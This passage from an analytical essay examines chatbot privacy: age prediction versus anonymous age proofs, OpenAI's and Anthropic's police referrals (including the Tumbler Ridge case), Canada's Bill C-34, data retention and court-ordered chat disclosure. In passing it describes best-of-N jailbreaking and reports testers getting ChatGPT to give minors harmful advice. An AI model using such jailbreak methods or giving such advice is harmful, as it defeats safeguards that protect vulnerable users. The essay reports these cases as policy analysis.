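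| Proof of age that hides identity | Only that the user is over 18 | The issuer knows who the user is, but need not know where they use the proof | Teenagers can borrow an adult's phone |

In the last method, a government office or bank checks a person's documents once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a chatbot company needs to check the person's age, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential for somebody over 18. It doesn't send the credential itself, so the company learns no name or birth date. If the phone makes a fresh proof each time, two companies can't compare proofs to find out that they share a customer.

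Anonymous proof of age is the best method for privacy because it doesn't involve examining anyone's behaviour, but it is inconvenient for adults. In the example above, all 90 million adults would have to prove their age, compared with 4.5 million under prediction. Much of the disagreement about age checks is over whether sparing most adults this effort justifies examining how all of them behave.

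A company could avoid most of that burden by giving everyone the restricted version and asking for proof of age only from people who want more. Discord announced teenage settings for all accounts in February 2026. After a backlash, it stressed that users needed to verify their age only for age-restricted servers and channels. It also said it could work out most users' ages from information it already had, so its plan still involved profiling. A restricted chatbot would frustrate adults who wanted to write a violent novel, and some would be embarrassed to ask for more, but the company wouldn't have to guess anybody's age.

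Protecting minors thus requires some rule that applies to every user, but it does not require a profile of every user.

### Whether prediction is worth its cost

One argument for predicting users' ages is that it can protect children whom other methods miss. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) cites research in which people posing as vulnerable 13-year-olds got ChatGPT to explain how to get drunk, advise them on hiding an eating disorder and write a suicide letter to their parents. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) called parental controls the most reliable tool for families until prediction was ready. But these controls don't help children with inattentive parents, and those children may need protection most. Prediction can protect them without their parents' help. Altman called ID checks "a privacy compromise for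 adults" but a worthwhile one, and prediction spares most adults from having to make it.

Defenders can also argue that OpenAI needs little new data, since it already stores people's chats and login times. Privacy advocates see this as part of the problem, because a company that can estimate age from the topics and timing of conversations could train a similar model to estimate whether someone is pregnant, ill or short of money, without users noticing. The system also raises concerns under the working test from earlier, since OpenAI can change what it predicts without outside approval, it covers people under no suspicion, and the age category stays with the account. An age category is a much less dangerous record than a note about suspected violence, but the chats and login times used to estimate it could reveal a lot more.

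The benefit to a correctly identified teenager also depends on how much safer the teenage version is. Common Sense Media found that it consistently refused explicit sexual role play but failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the group's experts thought necessary. The group compared teenage accounts before and after the launch, not with adult accounts, so its results don't measure how much a minor benefits from being given the teenage version instead of the adult one.

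Age prediction seems defensible for deciding who sees violent or sexual content, where a mistake causes an adult some inconvenience. It is much harder to defend as a basis for advertising or for contacting the authorities. OpenAI could greatly weaken the objection to profiling by letting any adult opt out with an anonymous proof of age, including adults the model already identifies correctly.

No method will catch everyone. According to Malwarebytes, Australia's internet regulator said that platforms had closed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks of the country's ban on social media for under-16s, yet many children were still getting in through simple workarounds. If legislators respond by demanding stricter checks, companies will handle more documents and face scans.

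### Duties to destroy the data

Some laws try to limit the danger by making companies delete what they collect. Australia's ban requires platforms to destroy personal information collected for age checks once they have used it for that purpose. Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would also require operators to destroy verification data after the process is complete, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Age checks would have to be both "effective" and "privacy-protective". The firm calls it an open question whether existing technology can meet all these demands together. The bill, which also contains duties for chatbot companies when a user is in crisis, had only reached its first reading, and its provisions may be years from taking effect.

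A duty to delete ID photos after checking them could have protected the people affected by the Discord breach, because the contractor would no longer have held their photos. But deletion makes later disputes harder to settle, because the platform can't use the ID to show a regulator that it checked properly. It could still keep the date and result of the check.

The duty suits ID checks better than prediction. An ID check ends when somebody confirms the date of birth, but ChatGPT's estimate can change as long as the person uses the account, so it is unclear when the process would be "complete". The estimate also draws on chats and login times that already existed, and a company could say that it keeps them for other reasons. To cover prediction properly, a law would have to limit what companies may infer from those records, as well as how long they keep a passport photo.

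## When does a conversation reach the police?

Canada's Bill C-34 also deals with chatbot users who seem about to hurt somebody. The government introduced it four months after an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had reviewed and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the year before without telling the police. Police with a warrant can demand a conversation, but only if they know there is something to look for. In a referral, the company chooses to report a user, under a standard it mostly writes itself.

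### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. The messages included references to gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal. Some employees debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided against it (Mother Jones, 2026). In a later letter to Canadian ministers, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said the company had banned the account but had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

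On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people and then died by suicide. The victims were two relatives at home, and five children and an educator at a secondary school. Dozens more people were hurt or traumatised. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and shared it with the police.

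Most of OpenAI's monitoring worked. Software flagged one account out of hundreds of millions, people reviewed it, and the company closed it. But the user responded to the ban by opening a new account, and OpenAI did not tell the police because the case did not meet the standard for a referral.

O'Leary's letter of 26 February said that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible", because someone may be about to commit an attack without having told ChatGPT its target, means and timing. If OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would report it under the new criteria.

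The change would matter to Owen, the warehouse worker who wrote that his manager would "be sorry on Monday" and asked what time he got in. His message gives a target and a time but no means. A reviewer who needed all three would not refer him to the police, but one using the newer criteria could, based on an overall impression of danger. Reviewers using those criteria can catch people who plan attacks without describing them, but they also catch more people who have a grievance and a bad temper.

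OpenAI said only that it changed its criteria for police referrals "several months ago", and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that it did not answer questions about exactly when. If it loosened the criteria before the shooting, as "several months" suggests, then for a while it probably held a record of the future shooter that met its new standard for a referral, and nobody reviewed that record again.

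Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted OpenAI to look again at all such cases. After a video call with Sam Altman in early March, Solomon said Altman had agreed to apply the new criteria to previously flagged accounts and report any that met them to the RCMP, Canada's national police. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

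Such a review is possible only because OpenAI keeps old flags. It might find another person planning an attack, and after Tumbler Ridge it is hard to argue against checking. But it would also put people at risk of being reported to the police for things they wrote when the worst they could expect was a ban. The monitoring would have the same purpose but more serious consequences, even for flags that OpenAI had already dealt with.

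### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn?

British Columbia announced in September 2026 that it had sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP about the Tumbler Ridge shooter and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The filing reads, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." No court has tested these claims, and outsiders can't judge how alarming the messages were because OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat logs.

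Victims and their families have filed similar claims in California. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. If the court agrees, it may never decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

American law does not usually hold people liable for failing to stop someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later did. The court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the intended victim or calling the police.

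In 1980 the same court refused to extend the duty to a threat against no specific person. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, a young offender had said he would kill some child in the neighbourhood if released. The county released him without warning the neighbourhood, and he killed a boy. The court held that the county had no duty to give such a broad warning.

OpenAI can argue that it is not a therapist, since it has no professional relationship with its users and never examines them. The 1980 decision would also help OpenAI if the Tumbler Ridge user named no victim. But OpenAI chose to look for violent users and employs people to assess how dangerous they are, so a court could find that it had to do this with reasonable care. The province would still have to show that a call would have made a difference. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour, so one more report might have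 made them act, or they might have filed it and done nothing.

A stalking case in San Francisco comes closer to *Tarasoff* because it has an identifiable victim. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Hoodline (2026) reported that her complaint alleges OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 and human reviewers then restored it. In November she sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse, with copies to the San Francisco police and the FBI. She says the company acknowledged the notice but did not follow up or warn the people named in the man's chats. According to the complaint, police arrested him in January on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat.

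OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the woman's claim that OpenAI acknowledged her notice in November. A judge ordered the account to stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The police also had her notice for months and could have acted on it too.

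### What American law allows

Federal law requires American companies to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. It allows but does not require them to report threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids email and online storage services to give the government the contents of people's communications without legal process, such as a warrant. However, a company may hand over communications that relate to an emergency if it believes in good faith that the emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury to any person and requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers account records such as names and addresses.

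The exception depends on what the company believes, and nobody has to approve the disclosure beforehand. The Act does not require the company to tell the user afterwards, and a company that relied on the exception in good faith has a defence if the user sues. Canada's federal privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies, but the company must inform the person in writing without delay.

Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it for messages people send to one another and files they store with a computing service, and a conversation with Claude is not quite either. If the Act does not apply, the main limit on what a company gives the police may be its own privacy policy, which it can change.

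Anthropic's current privacy policy, which took effect on 10 September 2026, lets the company share personal data with police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). This is looser than the Act's exception because it includes damage to property and does not mention an emergency. Anthropic's support pages describe a narrower exception for government requests, limited to emergencies that may result in "imminent physical harm or death" (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). A user who read only the support pages would expect more protection than the privacy policy gives.

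### Why companies treat self-harm differently

The Act's words "any person" include the user, so American law would let OpenAI call the police about a user who was about to take their own life. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring such cases to the police, which was a choice rather than a legal requirement.

OpenAI's stated reason was privacy, but the number of cases is a practical reason too. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people a week, far more than the police could visit. A visit from an armed officer can also make things worse for someone in despair. People who expected such a visit might stop telling ChatGPT how they felt, and then it couldn't direct them to a helpline.

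Danger to oneself and danger to others are hard to separate in individual cases. The Tumbler Ridge attack ended in suicide, and someone who writes about wanting to die may also be thinking of killing others. One reviewer might read a chat as a cry for help and send crisis workers to the user's home, while another might read it as a threat and send the police.

### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic reported threats against its staff and offices to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. In five of these cases, the threat appeared in a conversation with Claude or the company's customer support, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises police records obtained by the San Francisco Standard. Each time, Anthropic gave the police identifying details, sometimes including a phone number or billing address, even when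 its security staff doubted the threat.

In August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The employee who reported this told the police that he did not feel personally at risk, but that Anthropic took such threats seriously and wanted a record of this one. The user later told the Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed. The published accounts mention no charge against him.

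According to the reporter Daniel Boguslaw in The American Prospect, Anthropic named this man to the police but refused to show them his messages, citing internal policy. The refusal kept some of his words private, but it left the police with an accusation they couldn't check. Anthropic seems to have handled a later case differently. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reported that the company gave the FBI both the messages and the details of a South Korean user who had threatened its headquarters. The police visited the man and found no dangerous materials.

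Other reports vary a lot in how serious the threat looked:

- In June, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence and considered the threat credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man told the Standard that the company "did what it was supposed to do". He still uses Claude.
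- On 29 July, a user told Claude that they would bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Claude responded with a suicide helpline and an emergency number. Anthropic reported the user the next day, when its analyst did not think the threat credible because no attack had occurred.

It is hard to describe the report as an emergency that could not wait, because the threatened time had already passed and the company's own analyst doubted the threat. Wanting an incident documented is also not the same as believing that somebody is in danger. Anthropic may have had another legal basis, since the Stored Communications Act also lets a provider disclose information when necessary to protect its own rights or property.

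Any business that received these threats by post would probably call the police, and its employees would expect it to. Anthropic's position is odder because the threats arrived in a product that many people use to think aloud, and because Anthropic monitors those conversations itself, so its staff had to judge whether threats against their own employer were credible.

Boguslaw goes further and calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime" policing. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and one of its job postings lists activism alongside terrorism and crime among the threats an analyst will investigate. Treating protest as a security matter is a worrying step towards watching critics. But Boguslaw's example of protest tracking involved information from an outside company, Samdesk, and his article contains no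 evidence that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for activists.

In the Florida case, the reported threat was to a sheriff's office, not to Anthropic. According to the arrest report, a woman told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and early the next morning that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its reviewers reported them to the police. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. The sheriff said the woman later told deputies that she uses AI like a "diary".

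Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, that carries up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, for 2 November. No outcome appears to have been reported since.

This referral is easier to defend than the one in the August case. The woman named a target and said she had just obtained a weapon, so deputies had good reason to visit her. It is less clear whether she committed a crime. Florida's statute covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, so it would not cover a diary kept in a drawer. A court might find that it covers messages to Claude because Anthropic's staff can read them, in which case the monitoring that detected the threat would also have helped make it a crime.

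Her lawyer could also cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening violence. Prosecutors would struggle to show that if she really believed nobody would read her words. That belief becomes less plausible for later users once a case like hers is widely reported.

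### What Bill C-34 would require

Bill C-34 would add some public rules to this private system. The bill is now before the House of Commons heritage committee, which has one day of public testimony left and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will largely decide which amendments succeed.

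The text published by the Parliament of Canada separates help for the user from reports to the police. Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable, currently available crisis service where they can interact with a human. The section does not require the company to tell anyone who the user is.

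A company could not comply with section 51 without checking what everyone writes. Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires a company to search proactively for "harmful content", but this protects users less than it seems to. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists seven types of harmful content, including incitement to violence and material used to bully a child, but not a user's admission that they want to die.

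The chatbot could make this check itself as it reads each message and keep no record of the result. But section 25 requires companies to keep the records needed to determine whether they are complying. Their most obvious proof that a chatbot interrupts when it should is a log of the conversations it interrupted, which would include some of the most sensitive on the service. The government could avoid the need for such a log by accepting test results and anonymous counts as proof.

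Section 58 requires a company's digital safety plan to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force about a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. If the company has made such reports, the plan must also give their number, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The company must publish the plan, but without personal information or the circumstances of the reports.

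This is a duty to publish referral criteria. A company that never reported anyone could comply by stating that it had no criteria, as could one that set a very low threshold and described it accurately.

Pressure to report could come from two other sections. Section 17 requires the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when companies "should notify" the RCMP. Guidelines don't bind a company the way a statutory duty does, but a victim's family could cite them in a lawsuit as evidence of what a careful company does. Section 52 requires chatbot companies to take any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The government could plausibly use this power to make reporting to police compulsory without returning to Parliament.

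Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the public would be able to comment on the Commission's draft regulations before they took effect. Public comment offers some protection, but much less than Singapore's rule that only Parliament could add to the crimes for which police may use contact-tracing data. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reported that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effectiveness depends on the details. Nearly all of the details about police referrals are still unwritten.

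The table compares the standards that apply now with the one Canada proposes.

| Source of the standard | When a report is appropriate | Who is at risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's criteria in June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | Other people | Company policy |
| OpenAI's criteria by February 2026 | Credible and imminent risk, even without a stated target, means and timing | Other people | Company policy |
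| Anthropic's privacy policy of September 2026 | Good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm | Anyone, or property | Company policy |
| US Stored Communications Act | Good-faith belief that an emergency requires disclosure without delay | Anyone, including the user | Permission to disclose |
| Bill C-34, section 17 | Circumstances the regulator will define, where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | Other people | Guidance, if the bill passes |

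California and New York passed laws in 2025 that resemble section 51. They require companies that run companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to direct them to crisis services. California also requires companies to publish the procedure and, from July 2027, to report every year how often they direct users to these services. Neither law requires companies to contact the police.

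### Should companies report earlier?

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called OpenAI's promised changes "cold comfort" for Tumbler Ridge. He wants a national minimum threshold for reporting because he thinks companies can't be trusted to set their own when they face no apparent consequences for missing it. Solomon likewise said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake".

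The case supports Eby's complaint about who sets the threshold. The account did not meet OpenAI's standard in June 2025 but did by February 2026, although its messages had not changed. Canadians had no say in the standard either time, and their ministers had to summon the company's executives to learn how it worked.

The case is weaker evidence for a low reporting threshold, because everyone now reads the account knowing what its owner did. The reviewers saw it alongside other accounts with violent content, and OpenAI did not say in its letter how many of those it banned that month. Reporting all of them would be easy to defend if there were 20 in Canada, but if there were 2,000, the police would have had a long list of mostly harmless people and little basis for deciding whom to visit first.

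In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, proposes instead that companies publish the standards they use to escalate cases and report each year how often they disclose information to the authorities. Companies would then be judged on whether their process was sound and whether they followed it. If the standards turned out to be too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Section 58 would adopt much of this proposal.

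Geist also argues that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and sees little difference between an email and a chatbot conversation. The technology commentator Amber Mac disagrees, because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. The difference is real, since a chatbot can encourage an angry user in a way that an email service does not. But it is mainly a reason to regulate what chatbots say, and a weaker reason to report what users say, especially when the chatbot responded well.

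Publishing a bad threshold doesn't improve it. The public version of a safety plan would also leave out the circumstances of each report, which people would need to judge whether the company had applied its threshold sensibly. And Geist's approach offers little to a family whose child died because a company followed its published policy.

Other critics expect police to receive too many reports. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit, in *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what they would receive, including messages from people with mental health problems. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s new privacy policy*, gives examples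 of people who could set off the same detectors as a real attacker, such as a novelist writing a murder scene or someone working through intrusive thoughts.

A human reviewer should recognise that most novelists are writing fiction, so novelists are more at risk from automatic bans than from police referrals. People with violent intrusive thoughts are harder to judge. They may describe a target and a method in detail because the thoughts horrify them, and a reviewer looking for danger could easily mistake the description for a plan.

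### Why the threshold tends to fall

A company does not need to be careless about privacy to report too many people. Suppose it considers only its own costs when deciding whether to refer a flagged user. Let *p* be the chance that the user will commit an attack, *S* the cost to the company of having stayed silent before one, and *F* the cost to it of a false report. If a referral protects the company from blame, it will save money by reporting whenever:

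*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

This is the same as reporting whenever *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *S*).

Suppose a company would lose 100 million dollars in damages and business if it failed to report a user who then carried out an attack, while a false report would cost it 1,000 dollars in staff time. The company would then report anyone with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking. If it also had to pay 99,000 dollars to each person it wrongly reported, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, but they show that the threshold depends heavily on whether the company has to pay for wrongly reporting people.

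At present, hardly anyone challenges AI companies for wrongly reporting users to the police. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and the stalking case all blame OpenAI for doing too little. People who are wrongly reported may not know what the company told the police, may be too embarrassed to complain, and in the United States would have to overcome the good-faith defence. The company does not suffer the harm of a police visit or an arrest, so it does not consider that harm when deciding whether to report.

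OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour fits this account. OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible and promised to keep strengthening them, and Anthropic has reported threats that its own staff did not find credible. Both companies may also want to prevent deaths, which would lead to the same behaviour as the incentives.

Large fines could make this worse. In an Epoch Times article on Bill C-34's AI provisions, a civil-liberties group argues that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue, would give AI companies every incentive to avoid non-compliance. Torys puts the maximum fine for offences higher, at 5 percent of global revenue or 20 million dollars, whichever is greater. The bill as written contains no duty to call the police, so a company would not be fined for failing to do so. But a company unsure what the regulator will think of its safety plan may prefer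 to show that it reports many people.

Companies also face pressure to report less. OpenAI warns that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families, and a company known for calling the police will lose some users to one that isn't. A duty to warn could also encourage companies to review fewer conversations. British Columbia's case depends on OpenAI's employees having read the messages, so a rival that never reviewed violent conversations would be harder to accuse of ignoring them. Large companies seem unlikely to stop reviewing conversations, though, because after an attack they would have to explain why they had stopped.

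Canada's committee could discourage false reports by amending section 58. The bill would require companies to count their referrals but wouldn't require them to disclose the outcomes. An amendment could require the RCMP to tell each company how a case ended, and require the company to publish how many of its reports led to charges and how many led police to find no danger. It could also require that people be told they were reported, once telling them would no longer endanger anyone or an investigation. They could then correct the company's record and challenge a report made without good reason.

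## Who can reach the records once they are kept?

Suppose the reviewer at OpenAI dismisses the flag on Owen, the warehouse worker who asked what time his manager got in. Owen then takes his complaint to an employment tribunal, and his employer's lawyers ask for everything he wrote to ChatGPT about the manager. The lawyers had no part in the monitoring and don't care why the chat still exists.

A service that scans messages without storing them can make mistakes, but it has no stored messages to give to lawyers. Stored records can reach new people or be put to new uses by four routes. The company may volunteer them, as it does when it refers a user to the police. A court or police force may compel the company or the user to disclose them. The company may reuse them itself, for example to train a model. Finally, a breach may expose them, through theft or the company's own accident. Different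 people control each route, so a company that never refers anyone to the police may still have to obey a subpoena.

### How long companies keep chats

The retention periods below apply to personal accounts and come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice for Gemini.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
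| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 more days, or longer for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 more days, or longer for legal reasons or to combat violations | Chats that a person has reviewed stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period stated | 72 hours |
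| Flagged chats | No period stated | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years if a person reviews them; some data longer to prevent abuse |
| Safety scores | No period stated | Up to 7 years | No period stated |

Anthropic gives the most precise retention periods, and an automated flag can trigger them without a person confirming that the chat broke a rule. A wrongly flagged chat can therefore stay on file for two years and its score for seven. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Its storage rules don't shorten the retention periods for people who win an appeal. A score can be kept for five years after the chat is deleted, when neither the user nor a reviewer can check whether it was right.

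Investigators want records kept for a long time because people come back after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says it removes a phone number 30 days after a user deletes their account, unless it had disabled the account for a violation.

Other kinds of misuse show up much sooner. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic keeps exchanges with its strongest models for 30 days so that it can catch such patterns. It keeps exchanges longer only if it flags them or the law requires it.

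Keeping records for years is therefore easiest to justify when a human reviewer has confirmed a violation. If the reviewer dismisses a flag, as in Owen's case, the company could delete the score at once and treat the chat like any other. It would lose the chance to reconsider a mistaken dismissal, but it would still have its records of banned accounts, including the shooter's first account.

### The New York Times and the deleted chats

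The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used the newspaper's articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced them. The Times and other publishers wanted chat logs as evidence. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs it would otherwise delete.

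The court order overrode the 30-day limit on keeping deleted and temporary chats. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes a user's post, viewed more than a million times, complaining that deleted chats were "being saved to be investigated by a judge".

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with zero data retention.

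OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October OpenAI said it would still store a limited set of data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. The set probably begins in April because chats people deleted then were still within their 30-day limit when the order arrived. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain. It said that only a small legal and security team could open the remaining data, and only to meet legal obligations.

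By then, the two sides were also disputing which chats OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had wanted 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed searching the sample and handing over only chats that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. Stein upheld this order too, in January 2026. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the chats protected it well enough.

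The sample covered chats from December 2022 to November 2024, so most were probably chats that people had never tried to delete. Removing names doesn't make every chat anonymous, since a colleague could recognise Owen from the cut shifts and the question about cameras. But the publishers' lawyers have no reason to look for him and would risk punishment if they misused what they found.

The publishers had a better case than OpenAI's account suggests. Courts expect companies to preserve evidence once someone sues them. If user deletions were always exempt, what OpenAI's opponents could prove would depend partly on its storage rules. OpenAI also had a financial interest in the privacy argument, because the logs might help the publishers win.

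### Is a court order function creep?

The orders put chats to a use that had nothing to do with answering users or keeping them safe. The storage period went from 30 days to indefinite, and the recipients came to include the publishers' legal teams. But this does not fit Koops's definition of function creep well, because the change was not imperceptible. OpenAI contested the orders in open court and told its users about them. ChatGPT also kept doing what it had done before.

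If courts suspended deletion whenever someone sued an AI company, that would be closer to function creep. Each order might be reasonable, but users could no longer rely on the 30-day limit.

Koops's remedy, having those in charge of a system reassess its function, would not have helped much here, because OpenAI objected to the new use and lost. The working test for surveillance also treats a court as a safeguard because it can refuse a company's plans, but here the court authorised the new use. As with TraceTogether, an existing legal power overrode a promise about the data.

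Customers with zero data retention had the strongest protection because the company had no chats of theirs to preserve. A court might still order a company to start recording chats, but that is a much larger demand than ordering it to stop deleting them.

### The Tumbler Ridge logs

Judges in California now face a similar conflict over the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, which are evidence in the lawsuits against OpenAI. The company wanted the chats kept secret, but on 3 December 2026 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused a blanket seal, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

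OpenAI had relied on British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that limits when companies may disclose people's messages. Corley rejected all three arguments. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley called OpenAI's reference to privacy law "vague", and nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more that the motions had been pending. OpenAI had also not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, and the press had already published many of the messages.

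The court is due to release the documents on 8 December, without the conversations about weapons and explosives. The two sides have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing those conversations. The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

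The public has a strong interest in this release because people can't judge OpenAI's decision not to call the police without knowing what its reviewers read. It is less reassuring that only OpenAI argued for the privacy of the shooter, who is dead. OpenAI stood to gain from secrecy, as it did in the New York case. Judges have good reason to be sceptical when a defendant invokes its users' privacy, but the users' interest may still be real. Courts could appoint an independent lawyer to represent that interest when a case involves many people's chats or a user who cannot appear.

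Corley's comment on the Stored Communications Act could affect many more people. The Act does not let an email company give the contents of messages to a private litigant just because of a subpoena, so someone who sues an email user normally has to get the messages from that user. If ChatGPT falls outside the Act, its users lose this protection. Corley found only that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT, so another court could still decide that it does.

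OpenAI has made a separate constitutional argument for dismissing all 41 lawsuits. The company argues that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). If the court agrees, OpenAI could escape liability for what ChatGPT wrote, but such a ruling would not in itself give users a right to keep their chats private.

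### Chats in ordinary lawsuits

Most people are more likely to end up in a divorce or an employment dispute than in a case about a mass shooting. A Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in lawsuits never becomes public.

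A teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to his mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history and read his private question about what his father had meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. He settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. One of his lawyers said the chats did not affect the outcome.

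OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas that come through California courts. It notifies users before disclosing their data, where legally possible and appropriate, and may object if a litigant hasn't first tried to get the data from the opposing party. The employer's lawyers should therefore ask Owen first, which at least lets him argue that the chat about lying awake is irrelevant. But he can't safely delete it once the dispute has begun, because courts can penalise people for destroying evidence.

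Altman has called for an "AI privilege", which would give these conversations some of the protection that people have when they talk to a lawyer or doctor. The case for it is strongest when people use a chatbot in place of a therapist. But a broad privilege could keep evidence of what a chatbot did out of court, including in lawsuits against OpenAI. A narrower version could stop users' opponents in court from obtaining their conversations, while still letting users rely on them as evidence against the company.

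### Police demands

Under its policy in effect since January 2026, OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving American police the content of chats. A subpoena or court order is enough for other data, such as a name or email address. OpenAI makes an exception for emergencies. Anthropic also requires valid legal process except in emergencies, and tells users about requests, with some exceptions.

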